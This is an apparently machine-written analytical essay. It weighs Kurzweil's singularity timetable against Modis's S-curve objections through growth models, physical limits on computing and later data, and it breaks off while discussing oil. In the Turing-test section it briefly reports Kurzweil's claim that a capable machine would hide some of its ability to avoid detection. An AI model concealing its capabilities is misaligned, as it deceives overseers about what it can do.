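# The case against a Kurzweil-style singularity this century, from models of growth

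## What Kurzweil forecasts, and the three kinds of growth curve

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technological change becomes so fast, or machines so intelligent, that human affairs can no longer continue as before. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann remarked that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The present term comes from a 1993 essay by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, as Anders Sandberg recounts in *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

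In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works on artificial intelligence (AI) at Google, argued that the singularity would come before the middle of this century. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), its sequel, keeps the same timetable, with AI reaching the human level by 2029 and the singularity coming about 2045. The physicist Theodore Modis argued in 2012 that there will be no singularity in the 21st century. Both men reason from growth curves. Kurzweil sees technology growing exponentially, by a constant percentage per period, or faster, while Modis holds that all such growth eventually levels off. Much of their dispute is therefore about which curve technology follows and how much can be concluded from a curve's shape.

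### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the process behind his forecast the law of accelerating returns (Kurzweil 2001, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*). Sandberg summarizes it in three parts. First, the methods that come out of one stage of technology help to create the next. Kurzweil gives the example of computers in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, and now design them on computers that work out many of the details. Second, a technology that becomes more effective attracts more money and people, which raises the percentage rate of growth. Third, any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually stops producing improvements. Kurzweil expects a new method to take over then, so that the overall trend continues.

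Kurzweil relies most on the growth in how much computing a dollar buys. In 2024 he estimated that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, with the amount doubling roughly every sixteen months. He traces this trend back to the electromechanical machines of the 1880s, long before the transistor, and takes this as a reason to expect it to outlast the transistor.

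He contrasts this "historical exponential" view with an "intuitive linear" one, in which people assume the present pace will continue. One of his examples is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted the rest could be done in fifteen years. At a constant pace the work would have taken 10,000 years, but with output doubling every year it would take less than fourteen.

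Kurzweil applies similar arithmetic to progress as a whole. He estimates that the rate at which people change their basic technical methods doubles every decade, and he concludes that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. A smooth doubling every ten years gives closer to 15,000, so his figure is a round one, but his claim that this is a thousand times the progress of the 20th century does follow from ten doublings. Measuring a "rate of progress" is harder than doing this arithmetic. Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of milestones in cosmic and human history, and the choice of milestones is open to dispute.

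### What he says will happen

The 2029 forecast dates from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). It concerns the Turing test, in which a machine must communicate by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. Rules for the test differ, and Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than usual. In Kurzweil's view, a machine that validly passes has mastered language and common sense as people possess them. He adds that it would already exceed the best people in most fields and would have to hide some of its ability to avoid detection.

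Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. He predicts that this will extend human minds many millions of times over by 2045. In his view, people will merge with the machines rather than be replaced by them, and will do most of their thinking outside their biological brains. In the Q&A accompanying *The Singularity Is Near*, he also predicts that machine intelligence in 2045 will be one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. He expects it to get there by gaining access to its own design and improving it in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced people can no longer follow.

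Kurzweil writes that people will be able to live as long as they wish, that no distinction will remain between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality, and that molecular-scale devices will manufacture almost any product from cheap raw materials. He defines the singularity broadly, as a period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep in its effects that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". A Kurzweil-type singularity is such a transformation in about 2045, with machine intelligence far exceeding human intelligence.

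### Three claims under one name

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, and writers combine several of them without saying so. Three matter most for an argument from growth.

- **Mathematical infinity.** Some measured quantity, such as population or knowledge, follows a formula that gives an infinite value at a particular date.
- **An explosion of economic growth.** Output starts to grow many times faster than it does now.
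- **Machines far beyond people.** AI comes to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.

Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, believe the first claim literally. Kurzweil expressly rejects it. In 2005 he wrote that growth rates would become "so steep as to appear essentially vertical" but remain finite, and in 2024 he called "singularity" a metaphor for how hard it is to understand such a radical change. Sandberg complains that critics have still dismissed the whole subject on the grounds that infinities are unphysical.

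Some of these claims could also be true without the others. Robin Hanson, an economist whose models Sandberg reviews, found that machines able to replace human workers could make annual economic growth at least ten times faster than now, with output doubling in months. Growth would still be exponential, so output would never become infinite. This growth would not require any mind above the human level. Computer simulations of ordinary human brains could have the same effect, because their owners could copy them as fast as they could buy hardware.

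Machines could also surpass people without any acceleration. In a model Sandberg bases on an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low start. People barely notice the rise while the machines are far below them, so the steady progress looks like a sudden leap when machine intelligence passes through the narrow human range and beyond it.

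So evidence against one of the claims need not count against the others. If world population departs from a curve that leads to infinity, we learn very little about AI. Even if economic growth stays near its present rate, machines may still outdo people at most intellectual work if something else holds the economy back. Kurzweil's forecast rests mainly on the third claim, together with a more general claim about the pace of change.

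### Modis's objection

In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked Modis, a forecaster of growth processes who sat on its editorial board, to review Kurzweil's book. In his fullest reply, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that the kind of singularity Kurzweil describes will not take place during the 21st century. He confined himself to the near future because he thought horizons of several hundred years suit science fiction better than science.

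Modis makes three arguments. First, he argues that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. Second, he argues that some of the trends Kurzweil relies on had already begun to slow or were near their limits. His examples are US economic output, the number of transistors on a chip, Microsoft's Windows operating systems and the spread of the Internet. Third, he proposes that society restrains dangerous trends without anyone planning it. US deaths from car accidents, for example, stayed near 24 a year per 100,000 people for decades from the mid-1920s, although driving laws and the number of cars changed enormously. Modis reads this as a balance between the harm cars do and the value people find in them.

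He expects the rate of change to peak and then decline, rather than lead to a singularity. In that case, the baby-boom generation, which includes people born in the 1940s, would have lived through more change than any generation before or after it.

These arguments are mostly about the pace of change. Modis argues separately that machines will not surpass people, and those arguments have little to do with curves. He predicts that demand for computing power will run out long before it reaches the extreme levels Kurzweil projects, much as nobody now wants a thinner pocket calculator. He adds that fast calculation is only one part of intelligence, and that people would refuse to give machines the power to overtake them. He also argues that machines would need working bodies of their own to study the human body as people study monkeys, but could not build those bodies without the very knowledge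 they were seeking. This argument holds only if machines must start without human laboratories or human science. At the end of this passage Modis also drops his own limit and extends his reassurance to 2700, a date he calls far-fetched elsewhere in the chapter.

### The exponential, the hyperbola and the S-curve

Each curve in this dispute comes from a simple rule for how fast a quantity grows. Let x be the size of the quantity, t the time in years and k a positive constant. Then dx/dt is the yearly rate at which x is growing at a given moment.

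**Exponential growth** follows the rule

dx/dt = kx.

Exponential growth is proportional to size, so the percentage rate stays constant. The solution is x = x₀eᵏᵗ, where x₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The quantity keeps doubling, and every doubling takes the same time.

**Hyperbolic growth** follows the rule

dx/dt = kx².

Here the percentage growth rate is kx, which rises as the quantity grows. The solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), where x becomes infinite. That date is a finite-time singularity. Any power of x greater than 1 on the right-hand side of the equation, not only the square, leads to infinity at a finite date.

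**The S-curve**, or logistic curve, follows the rule

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M),

where M is the ceiling. The percentage rate starts close to k while x is small and falls to zero as x nears M. Modis puts the rule in words: growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. The solution is x = M/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the midpoint. The curve climbs almost exponentially at first, is steepest when x is half the ceiling, and then flattens.

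To see how differently the three curves end, suppose each quantity starts at 1, with k = 0.1 a year, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 7.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve (ceiling 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.51 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.18 |
| 30 | 20.1 | none | 5.39 |
| 50 | 148 | none | 6.73 |

The infinity in the third column comes from the hyperbola's shrinking doubling times. Its first doubling takes five years, the next takes two and a half, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The exponential takes 6.9 years for every doubling, so it never reaches infinity. After the tenth year, the hyperbola's formula gives negative numbers, which make no sense for a population or an economy. Sandberg treats such a breakdown as a sign that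 some factor missing from the model must take over near that date, or that growth passes into a different regime. He says the model may still describe the earlier years well.

After five years the three values are still between 1.5 and 2. With noisy data, an observer could easily mistake one curve for another, and the S-curve's ceiling, which matters most for the long run, would be the hardest thing to estimate. Any ceiling rules out infinity, but machines could still far surpass people on the way up an S-curve unless its ceiling is too low for that.

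### Why an exponential gives no special date

Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee" of the curve, the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach it, and in 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the steep part in the early 2020s. An exponential has no such place. Its percentage growth is the same at every moment, and on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it is a straight line from beginning to end, as Modis points out. The bend that people see on an ordinary graph comes from the height of the vertical axis. If someone redraws the same curve with an axis a thousand times taller, the bend moves ten doublings to the right. In the example above that is a shift of 69 years. (Modis goes on to give the knee a meaning of his own, in terms of the S-curve's ceiling.)

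An exponential has no finite-time singularity, meaning that it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that estimate, the rate in 2045 would be about 23 times that of 2000, and the rate in 2055 about 45 times. Those would be great changes, but nothing on the curve distinguishes 2045 from the years around it.

Kurzweil often claims that growth is "double exponential", meaning that the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such growth is far faster than a plain exponential, but the quantity is still finite on every date. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at first by 10% a year, with that rate also growing by 10% a year, reaches 5.6 after ten years and about 194 million after thirty.

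Sandberg shows that Kurzweil's mathematical model avoids a finite-time singularity only because of an assumption about spending. In the model, knowledge improves computers and better computers add to knowledge, which by itself produces exponential growth. Kurzweil also assumes that spending on computation grows exponentially, which makes the growth double exponential. Sandberg asks why spending should grow at a fixed rate, when more knowledge would presumably make the economy richer and allow more spending. If knowledge did increase spending in this way, the model would reach infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil considered faster growth of this kind in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and tentatively ruled it out because infinite information seemed so unlikely to him. That is a reasonable ground for distrusting a formula near its infinite point, but a weaker one for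 choosing the slower curve in the decades before.

Kurzweil gets his date of 2045 from computing power crossing a level that he chose, because the curve alone does not supply one. He likes a similar story about a lake in which lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1% of the water when the owner leaves on holiday and all of it seven doublings later, on a date determined by the size of the lake. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. In the early 2030s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. One year's new machines will then match all human brains. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's production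 will exceed all human brains a billion times over.

Kurzweil's calculation would allow an earlier date, since machines match humanity's computing capacity in the early 2030s. He sets the date later, after machine capacity has grown by a further factor of a billion, based on his judgement of how much computing it would take to transform human life. He also grants that computing capacity alone does not determine intelligence.

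The last step, a billionfold increase in computing per dollar, takes thirty doublings. Fitting them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s requires a doubling about every five months. In the 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil starts from a higher level, with 1,000 dollars buying a thousand times the power of one brain by 2030, which would allow nearly eight months per doubling. Either pace is much faster than the sixteen months he reported in 2024, so his date depends on double exponential growth, not just exponential growth. At a steady sixteen months, thirty doublings would take forty years. On his own premises, that would move the threshold from the mid-2040s to the early 2070s, still within the century for which Modis ruled it out.

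## The argument that every exponential becomes an S-curve

Modis expects every exponential to turn into an S-curve because anything that multiplies eventually runs short of something. Rabbits in a fenced field run out of grass, and a new product runs out of new customers. Kurzweil accepts this but, as Modis reports, thinks technology will level off only after the singularity, when it no longer matters. They therefore disagree about how much growth remains, which Modis tries to calculate.

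### From the knee to the ceiling

Every S-curve has a matching exponential, which it follows almost exactly at first. For the S-curve M/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), the matching exponential is M·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the exponential by the S-curve gives 1 + e^(k(t − t₀)). If p is the penetration, the present level as a share of the ceiling, then e^(k(t − t₀)) equals p/(1 − p). The exponential therefore exceeds the S-curve by p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. (Modis describes these gaps as fractions of the ceiling, but the figures in his table are fractions of the S-curve's present value.)

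| Penetration | Exponential exceeds S-curve by | Ceiling as a multiple of the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10 |
| 13% | 14.9% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33.3% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis judges that nobody can confuse an exponential with an S-curve once the two differ by 15%, which happens when the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling. The ceiling is then 7.7 times the present level, which he rounds down to 7.

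Modis then defines Kurzweil's "knee" as the moment when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious impact on society. The knee can therefore come no later than 13% penetration. He sets the earliest possible point at 10%, on the rule that nothing below a tenth of its final size can seriously affect society. He compares a process below that size to a tree seedling, which rabbits can eat and larger animals can trample.

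*There Will Be No Singularity*, a short version of the argument by Modis, uses only these two limits and concludes that 7-fold to 10-fold growth remains. The longer chapter adds US oil production, the number of transistors on Intel's chips and world population. Modis puts their knees at about 7%, 12% and 8% of their ceilings. At 7%, the ceiling is about 14 times the level at the knee, and he takes this as the most growth that any trend can have left at that point. He considers that too little to be alarming.

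If he is right, Kurzweil's timetable fails. Fourteen-fold growth is less than four doublings, while the last step of Kurzweil's calculation alone takes thirty.

### What the calculation leaves open

The 15% test gives only a minimum for the remaining growth. A trend at 1% of its ceiling differs from its matching exponential by 1%, too little to notice in most data. It looks as exponential as a trend at 10%, but it has a hundredfold increase ahead of it. A series that still looks exponential therefore has at least 7.7-fold growth left, and perhaps growth by a factor of thousands. Modis's maximum depends entirely on the 10% rule and his three cases.

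The rule confuses size relative to the ceiling with size relative to the surroundings. A redwood seedling is vulnerable because it is small compared with a rabbit, but a redwood that will grow to 90 metres is safe from rabbits long before it reaches nine. Kurzweil's *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* gives a similar example from computer networks. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth from 10 million to 80 million had far deeper effects, although the curve looked the same. The effects depended on how many machines were connected, whatever the final number would be.

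One of Modis's own fits conflicts with the rule. From 2,000 years of population data he obtains an S-curve with a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, which he admits is very uncertain. The six billion people alive in 2000 were 0.3% of that number. By the 10% rule, population growth could not yet have had any serious impact on society. (Modis also puts the penetration at 23%, which does not fit that ceiling. It would imply a ceiling of about 26 billion, and the rule would then exclude any serious impact before about 1950.)

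The three cases are weak support too, because Modis decides where each knee lies. For transistors he also takes the ceiling from a forecast. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore expected three more generations of chips, which Modis counts as three doublings, so he puts the present level at one-eighth of the ceiling, or 12.5%. Cases like these can illustrate a knee near 10%, but they cannot rule out a trend that matters greatly at 1% of its ceiling or less.

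Computing per dollar seems to be such a trend. Kurzweil estimates that it has grown 11,200-fold since 2005, when he placed technology near the knee of its curve. If that estimate is even roughly right, the growth is about 800 times Modis's maximum of 14-fold. Modis could answer that more than one S-curve contributed to the increase, but then a 14-fold limit on each curve does not limit the total.

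### When one S-curve follows another

In a reply to the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil describes the successive methods of computing as a cascade of S-curves that together form an exponential. They run from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, they turned to transistors, which work differently. Kurzweil expects the pressure for a new method to rise as the old one nears its limit, and he names three-dimensional circuits as the next one.

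His data show no long pause at these changes of method. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil reported that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His 2024 figure for the doubling time, sixteen months, is slower than that one-year rate. A cascade of S-curves can also produce enormous growth from modest steps. If each curve multiplied computing per dollar by 14, eight in a row would multiply it by more than a billion.

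Modis replies that the small S-curves are steps in a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves. He adds that growth slows between steps and, as a first approximation, expects the slow periods to last about as long as the fast ones. For microchips, he predicted a lull of about twenty years. At that pace, eight steps would take about three centuries.

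The lulls between successive S-curves need not be deep. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, calculated that one growth process follows another most smoothly when the new one is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. With that spacing, and if both processes are the same size, growth in the middle of the lull is still about 40% of its peak rate. The slowdown is milder if the new process is larger.

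A larger S-curve would eventually end the cascade, but we still need to know how high its ceiling is. Modis offers a way to estimate this from the small steps. When he divides a large S-curve into smaller ones, each with its own life cycle, the life cycles become longer towards the middle of the large curve and shorter again afterwards. He lists how long they are at each stage, compared with the longest:

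| Life-cycle length, relative to the longest | Level of the large S-curve, first half | Level of the large S-curve, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.30 | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.41 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.70 | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Modis imagines a labourer who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as before. Product life cycles have shrunk to about a third of their former length, so the labourer can conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Modis used the same method to estimate when the development of Windows would end.

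Kurzweil would draw the opposite conclusion from the same boxes, because accelerating progress would also make product names change more often. Life cycles alone cannot show which of them is right. The size of the steps could help, since on Modis's curve the steps become smaller as well as shorter after the midpoint. If the steps were short but each brought as large an improvement as before, that would count against Modis.

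### Why early data leave the ceiling open

Fitting an S-curve to data from before its midpoint is an unreliable way to estimate the ceiling, because the ceiling has little effect on the data that early. The early part of an S-curve is almost exponential, and an exponential has only a starting level and a growth rate. The only evidence of the ceiling is the small gap between the two curves, which measurement errors and slight changes in the growth rate can easily hide.

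Two S-curves whose ceilings differ a hundredfold show how large the problem is. The first starts at 1, has a growth constant k of 0.2 a year and levels off at 50. The second starts at 1.01, has a k of 0.1885 a year and levels off at 5,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 50 | Ceiling of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| 8 | 4.59 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 6.55 | 6.64 |
| 20 | 26.4 | 43.4 |
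| 30 | 44.6 | 273 |
| 40 | 49.2 | 1,377 |

In the even-numbered years up to year 10, the two curves differ by at most 1.5%. With measurements accurate to 10%, an analyst in year 10 would have no good reason to prefer either ceiling. By then the lower curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the point at which Modis says an S-curve can no longer be confused with an exponential. His comparison holds the growth rate fixed, but an analyst fitting a curve can adjust the rate to remove most of the difference.

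Modis and Alain Debecker measured this kind of uncertainty with about 35,000 fits to simulated data, reported in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis 1994). As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. A trend at its knee has covered at most 13% of its curve, which is too little for this rule to apply. For the population curve with a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, the same kind of calculation gave an uncertainty of up to 75% in either direction, and even that assumes population follows a single S-curve.

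Modis warned in 2007 that every fitting program tends to place the S-curve's ceiling too low, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, he usually fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. He also asks forecasters for a reason to expect an S-curve, such as something that multiplies while competing for a limited resource. The forecast can also depend on what they choose to count. Modis got very different forecasts for Microsoft when he fitted its quarterly revenue and its cumulative revenue.

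Epidemics are a favourite example of natural S-curves, but a slowdown in one can reveal little about what comes next. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the first COVID-19 wave in Spain, with people entering and leaving confinement, and fitted the model to case numbers from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model matched those numbers well, but its predictions ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The researchers calculated a 26% probability that the lockdown then in force would bring cases to a peak. Cases did peak around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the calculation was wrong.

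Better data would not have removed the problem. Even when Castro and colleagues gave the model complete, error-free data from a simulation, the data from the growing phase were consistent with widely different futures. In their model, confinement always bends the curve downwards. Infections then decline if confinement is strict enough, but otherwise they keep growing exponentially at a slower rate. An epidemic under lockdown differs in many ways from progress in computing, but a bend in a technology trend can likewise mark either the approach to a ceiling or a change to a lower, steady growth rate.

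Forecasts that a trend is about to level off can also fail for years in a row. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook, which repeatedly forecast that solar power installations would level out, while they kept growing at about the same rate. The blog post accepts that all exponentials eventually turn into S-curves, and objects only to the assumption that they do so just when someone analyses them.

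### Ceilings from physics

Physics can set a ceiling without any curve fitting. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips erase bits in every calculation because they discard intermediate results.

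Today's chips use far more energy than this minimum. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip from 2022, at nearly 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second while drawing up to 700 watts. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The achievable improvement is much smaller, because each operation erases many bits and reliable switching takes more than the minimum energy.

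The table below shows three possible floors. The highest assumes that an operation erases 1,000 bits and that erasing each bit takes 100 times the minimum energy. These are round numbers for illustration, not engineering estimates. The dates assume that efficiency doubles every two and a half years from 2022. Kurzweil's figure for the mid-2040s is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, or 10³⁵ operations per second. The last column compares the power needed to run that much computing with all the sunlight reaching the Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

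| Floor per operation | Improvement left | Reached in about | Power for 10³⁵ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits at 100 times the minimum | 2,400-fold | 2050 | 170 times all sunlight |
| 1,000 bits at the minimum | 240,000-fold | 2067 | 1.7 times all sunlight |
| 1 bit at the minimum | 240 million-fold | 2092 | 0.2% of all sunlight |

On these assumptions, chips that work as today's do will reach their limit before 2100, perhaps around mid-century. This supports Modis's claim that the trend has a ceiling within the period he discusses. But even the highest floor leaves room for far more than 14-fold growth.

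The table implies that ordinary chips could not reach Kurzweil's billionfold level on Earth unless each operation erased very few bits at close to the minimum energy. Kurzweil's answer is reversible computing, in which a machine can run each logical step backwards and so need not erase its intermediate results. Landauer's limit does not apply to steps that erase nothing. Kurzweil calculates that one kilogram of matter computing this way could perform 10⁴² operations per second without becoming hot. His 2045 level therefore depends on a new kind of computing. Reversible chips are still experimental, and they generally save energy by running more slowly.

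Machines could surpass people with far less. At the highest floor in the table, Kurzweil's figure for all human brains, 10²⁶ operations per second, would take about 29 gigawatts, roughly the output of thirty large power stations. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, enough to run nearly 700 times that capacity. These comparisons rest on two uncertain assumptions, that Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is right and that his "computations" are similar to a chip's operations. Modis expects demand for computing power to run out at least 25 powers of ten below the 10⁵⁰ operations per second that Kurzweil considers ultimately possible, which puts Modis's limit at about 10²⁵. Running that many operations per second would take only three gigawatts at the highest floor, so physics does not impose Modis's limit.

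Heat also limits growth in total energy use, since almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) modelled Earth-like planets where energy use grows exponentially. At about 1% growth a year, such a planet may become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from its star or from fuels on the planet. At 3% a year, according to *A Less Bleak Lesson from the Silent Universe*, a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, people would within 300 years need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and within 400 their waste heat would boil away the oceans.

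Neither growth rate brings the world near these limits by 2100. Starting from 20 terawatts in 2026, growth of 1% a year gives about 42 terawatts at the end of the century, and 3% gives about 180. The larger figure is 0.1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

Explosive economic growth could change this if energy use grew with output. At 13% a year, energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth by about 2100. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level in thirteen years. Waste heat would then end the explosive growth within decades, but only after energy use had grown several thousandfold.

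## How the S-curve forecasts turned out

In 2012, Modis attached numbers and dates to several of his S-curves, which can now be checked against nearly fourteen years of later data. The height of a ceiling and the date of reaching it need separate scores, because a trend can pass the forecast ceiling and still slow down, as transistor counts have.

### Transistors per chip

The number of transistors in Intel's microprocessors had doubled every two years since the early 1970s. Modis fitted an S-curve to this count and required the curve to level off by the late 2020s, so he assumed the end date rather than deriving it from the fit. Gordon Moore expected three more generations, and Modis concluded from this that the count would grow less than eightfold. Poulson, an Intel server processor that he cited as support for the S-curve, came out in 2012 with 3.1 billion transistors, and eight times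 that is about 25 billion.

Intel no longer publishes transistor counts for most of its processors, so the comparison has to use chips from other makers. IBM's Telum II, a server processor from 2024, has 43 billion transistors on one die (a single piece of silicon). Nvidia's largest graphics chips provide a longer series of counts from one company.

| What counts as one chip | 2012 | Latest | Growth | Average doubling time |
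|---|---|---|---|---|
| One die | 7.1 billion | 104 billion (Blackwell, 2024) | 15-fold | 3.1 years |
| One package | 7.1 billion | 336 billion (Rubin, 2026) | 47-fold | 2.5 years |

A package, the housing sold as one chip, can now contain several dies. The machines that print chips expose at most about 860 square millimetres at a time, and the largest dies already fill most of that area. Nvidia therefore joins two dies in each Blackwell package, for a total of 208 billion transistors. Cerebras uses almost a whole silicon wafer as one chip. Its 2024 model has 4 trillion transistors on more than fifty times the area of an ordinary large die.

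Multi-chip packages greatly increased the transistor count, but even single dies have exceeded the eightfold limit. Modis was right that growth would slow, since doubling now takes longer than two years by either of Nvidia's counts. It is still unclear whether growth will end by the late 2020s. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, plans to start producing a denser generation in 2028.

### Internet users

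Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, reported that 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of people elsewhere used the Internet. He declared the boom over and predicted no significant growth in the rest of the world for a couple of decades. In 2012 he put the US ceiling at 72%, which he thought the country had already reached, and expected the EU to stay close to 67%. He expected the rest of the world to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years.

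Internet use outside the US and the EU had almost reached Modis's ceiling when the forecast appeared. Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014), an analyst's blog post, counts 2.5 billion users worldwide at the end of 2012. Subtracting US and EU users, using Modis's percentages, leaves about 1.9 billion, or 31% of the population elsewhere. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 6 billion people, or 74% of the world's population, used the internet in 2025. The share is above 90% in both the US and the EU and about 70% elsewhere, more than twice the forecast ceiling.

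Modis had reasoned that poorer countries first needed infrastructure, nourishment and education. Cheap smartphones and mobile networks removed much of that obstacle by letting people go online without a fixed line or a desktop computer. He also partly attributed Europe's lower share to a way of life less open to change, remarking that Europeans own fewer cars and never went to the Moon. The gap between Europe and America has since almost closed.

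Another S-curve forecast of internet use did much better. Asymco compared the share of people online with the share offline, which sets the ceiling at 100% of the population, whereas Modis tried to infer his ceiling from a temporary slowdown. Asymco projected that 39% of the world would be online by the end of 2013 and that saturation would come no earlier than 2030. At that pace the curve reaches roughly 80% by 2025, a little above the actual figure.

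### Output and prices

Modis compared how closely an S-curve and an exponential fit US gross domestic product (GDP) after inflation. The measure was chi-square, which adds up the squared gaps between a curve and the data, each scaled by the expected error, so a lower value means a closer fit. The S-curve scored 1112 and the exponential 3250. Modis concluded that the growth rate would slow progressively from 2013.

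This comparison is weaker than it looks. With about eighty yearly figures, a good fit should have a chi-square near eighty. If his error estimates were right, then, neither curve described the economy well. Chi-square also counts each year as separate evidence, even though a recession pushes several consecutive years off the curve together.

The forecast slowdown has not happened. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, US real GDP grew by about 1.8% a year from 2000 to 2012 and about 2.4% from 2012 to 2024. Growth in 2025 was about 2%. The earlier period includes the financial crisis, which makes the later one look better. Even so, fairly steady growth fits an exponential, though the US economy grew faster than this in most of the second half of the 20th century.

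Modis (2013), in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, published the parameters of a similar fit, which makes a more exact test possible. For real GDP per person, in thousands of 2005 dollars, his curve is

85.0/(1 + e^(−0.029(t − 2004.8))) − 1.6,

where t is the year. It gives about 52,400 dollars for 2024. Applying the official growth rates to the 2012 level gives about 53,300 dollars, less than 2% higher. That looks like a success, but the curve stood about 5% above the data in 2012, and growth since then has been faster than it implies. Steady growth of 2% a year from the 2012 level would have led to about 54,900 dollars. The true figure lies between the two, so it cannot yet decide between an S-curve and an exponential.

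Modis made bolder forecasts for GDP per person in current dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation. He estimated that the US had completed 77.6% of an S-curve with a ceiling of about $63,800, and predicted that yearly growth would fall to 1.1% by 2020 and 0.5% by 2030. He noted that the International Monetary Fund's forecasts rose above his 90% confidence band, but he preferred his own curve. US GDP per person passed the ceiling in 2019 and reached about $86,000 in 2024.

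He also predicted from the ratio of the two curves that consumer prices would soon begin a gentle decline, but they rose by about 37% between 2012 and 2024. Japan was his clearest example of a completed S-curve, with GDP per person levelling off at about 4 million yen in the early 1990s. He wrote that there were "no uncertainties" around this fit, but GDP per person was about 4.9 million yen in 2024. Changes in how statisticians define GDP have raised measured GDP by only a few per cent in either country, far too little to explain these gaps.

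These forecasts failed because prices don't approach a ceiling, as an S-curve assumes. Central banks influence prices, and both the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of Japan have aimed for 2% inflation since 2012 or 2013. As long as they meet that target, GDP in current money can keep rising even if output doesn't grow.

### Crude oil

Oil should suit the method better, because the amount in the ground is finite. Modis fitted an S-curve to cumulative US crude oil production since 1859 and called the fit very close. He estimated that production had reached about 20% of its ceiling by 1951. The total by then was about 43 billion barrels, which implies a ceiling near 215 billion.

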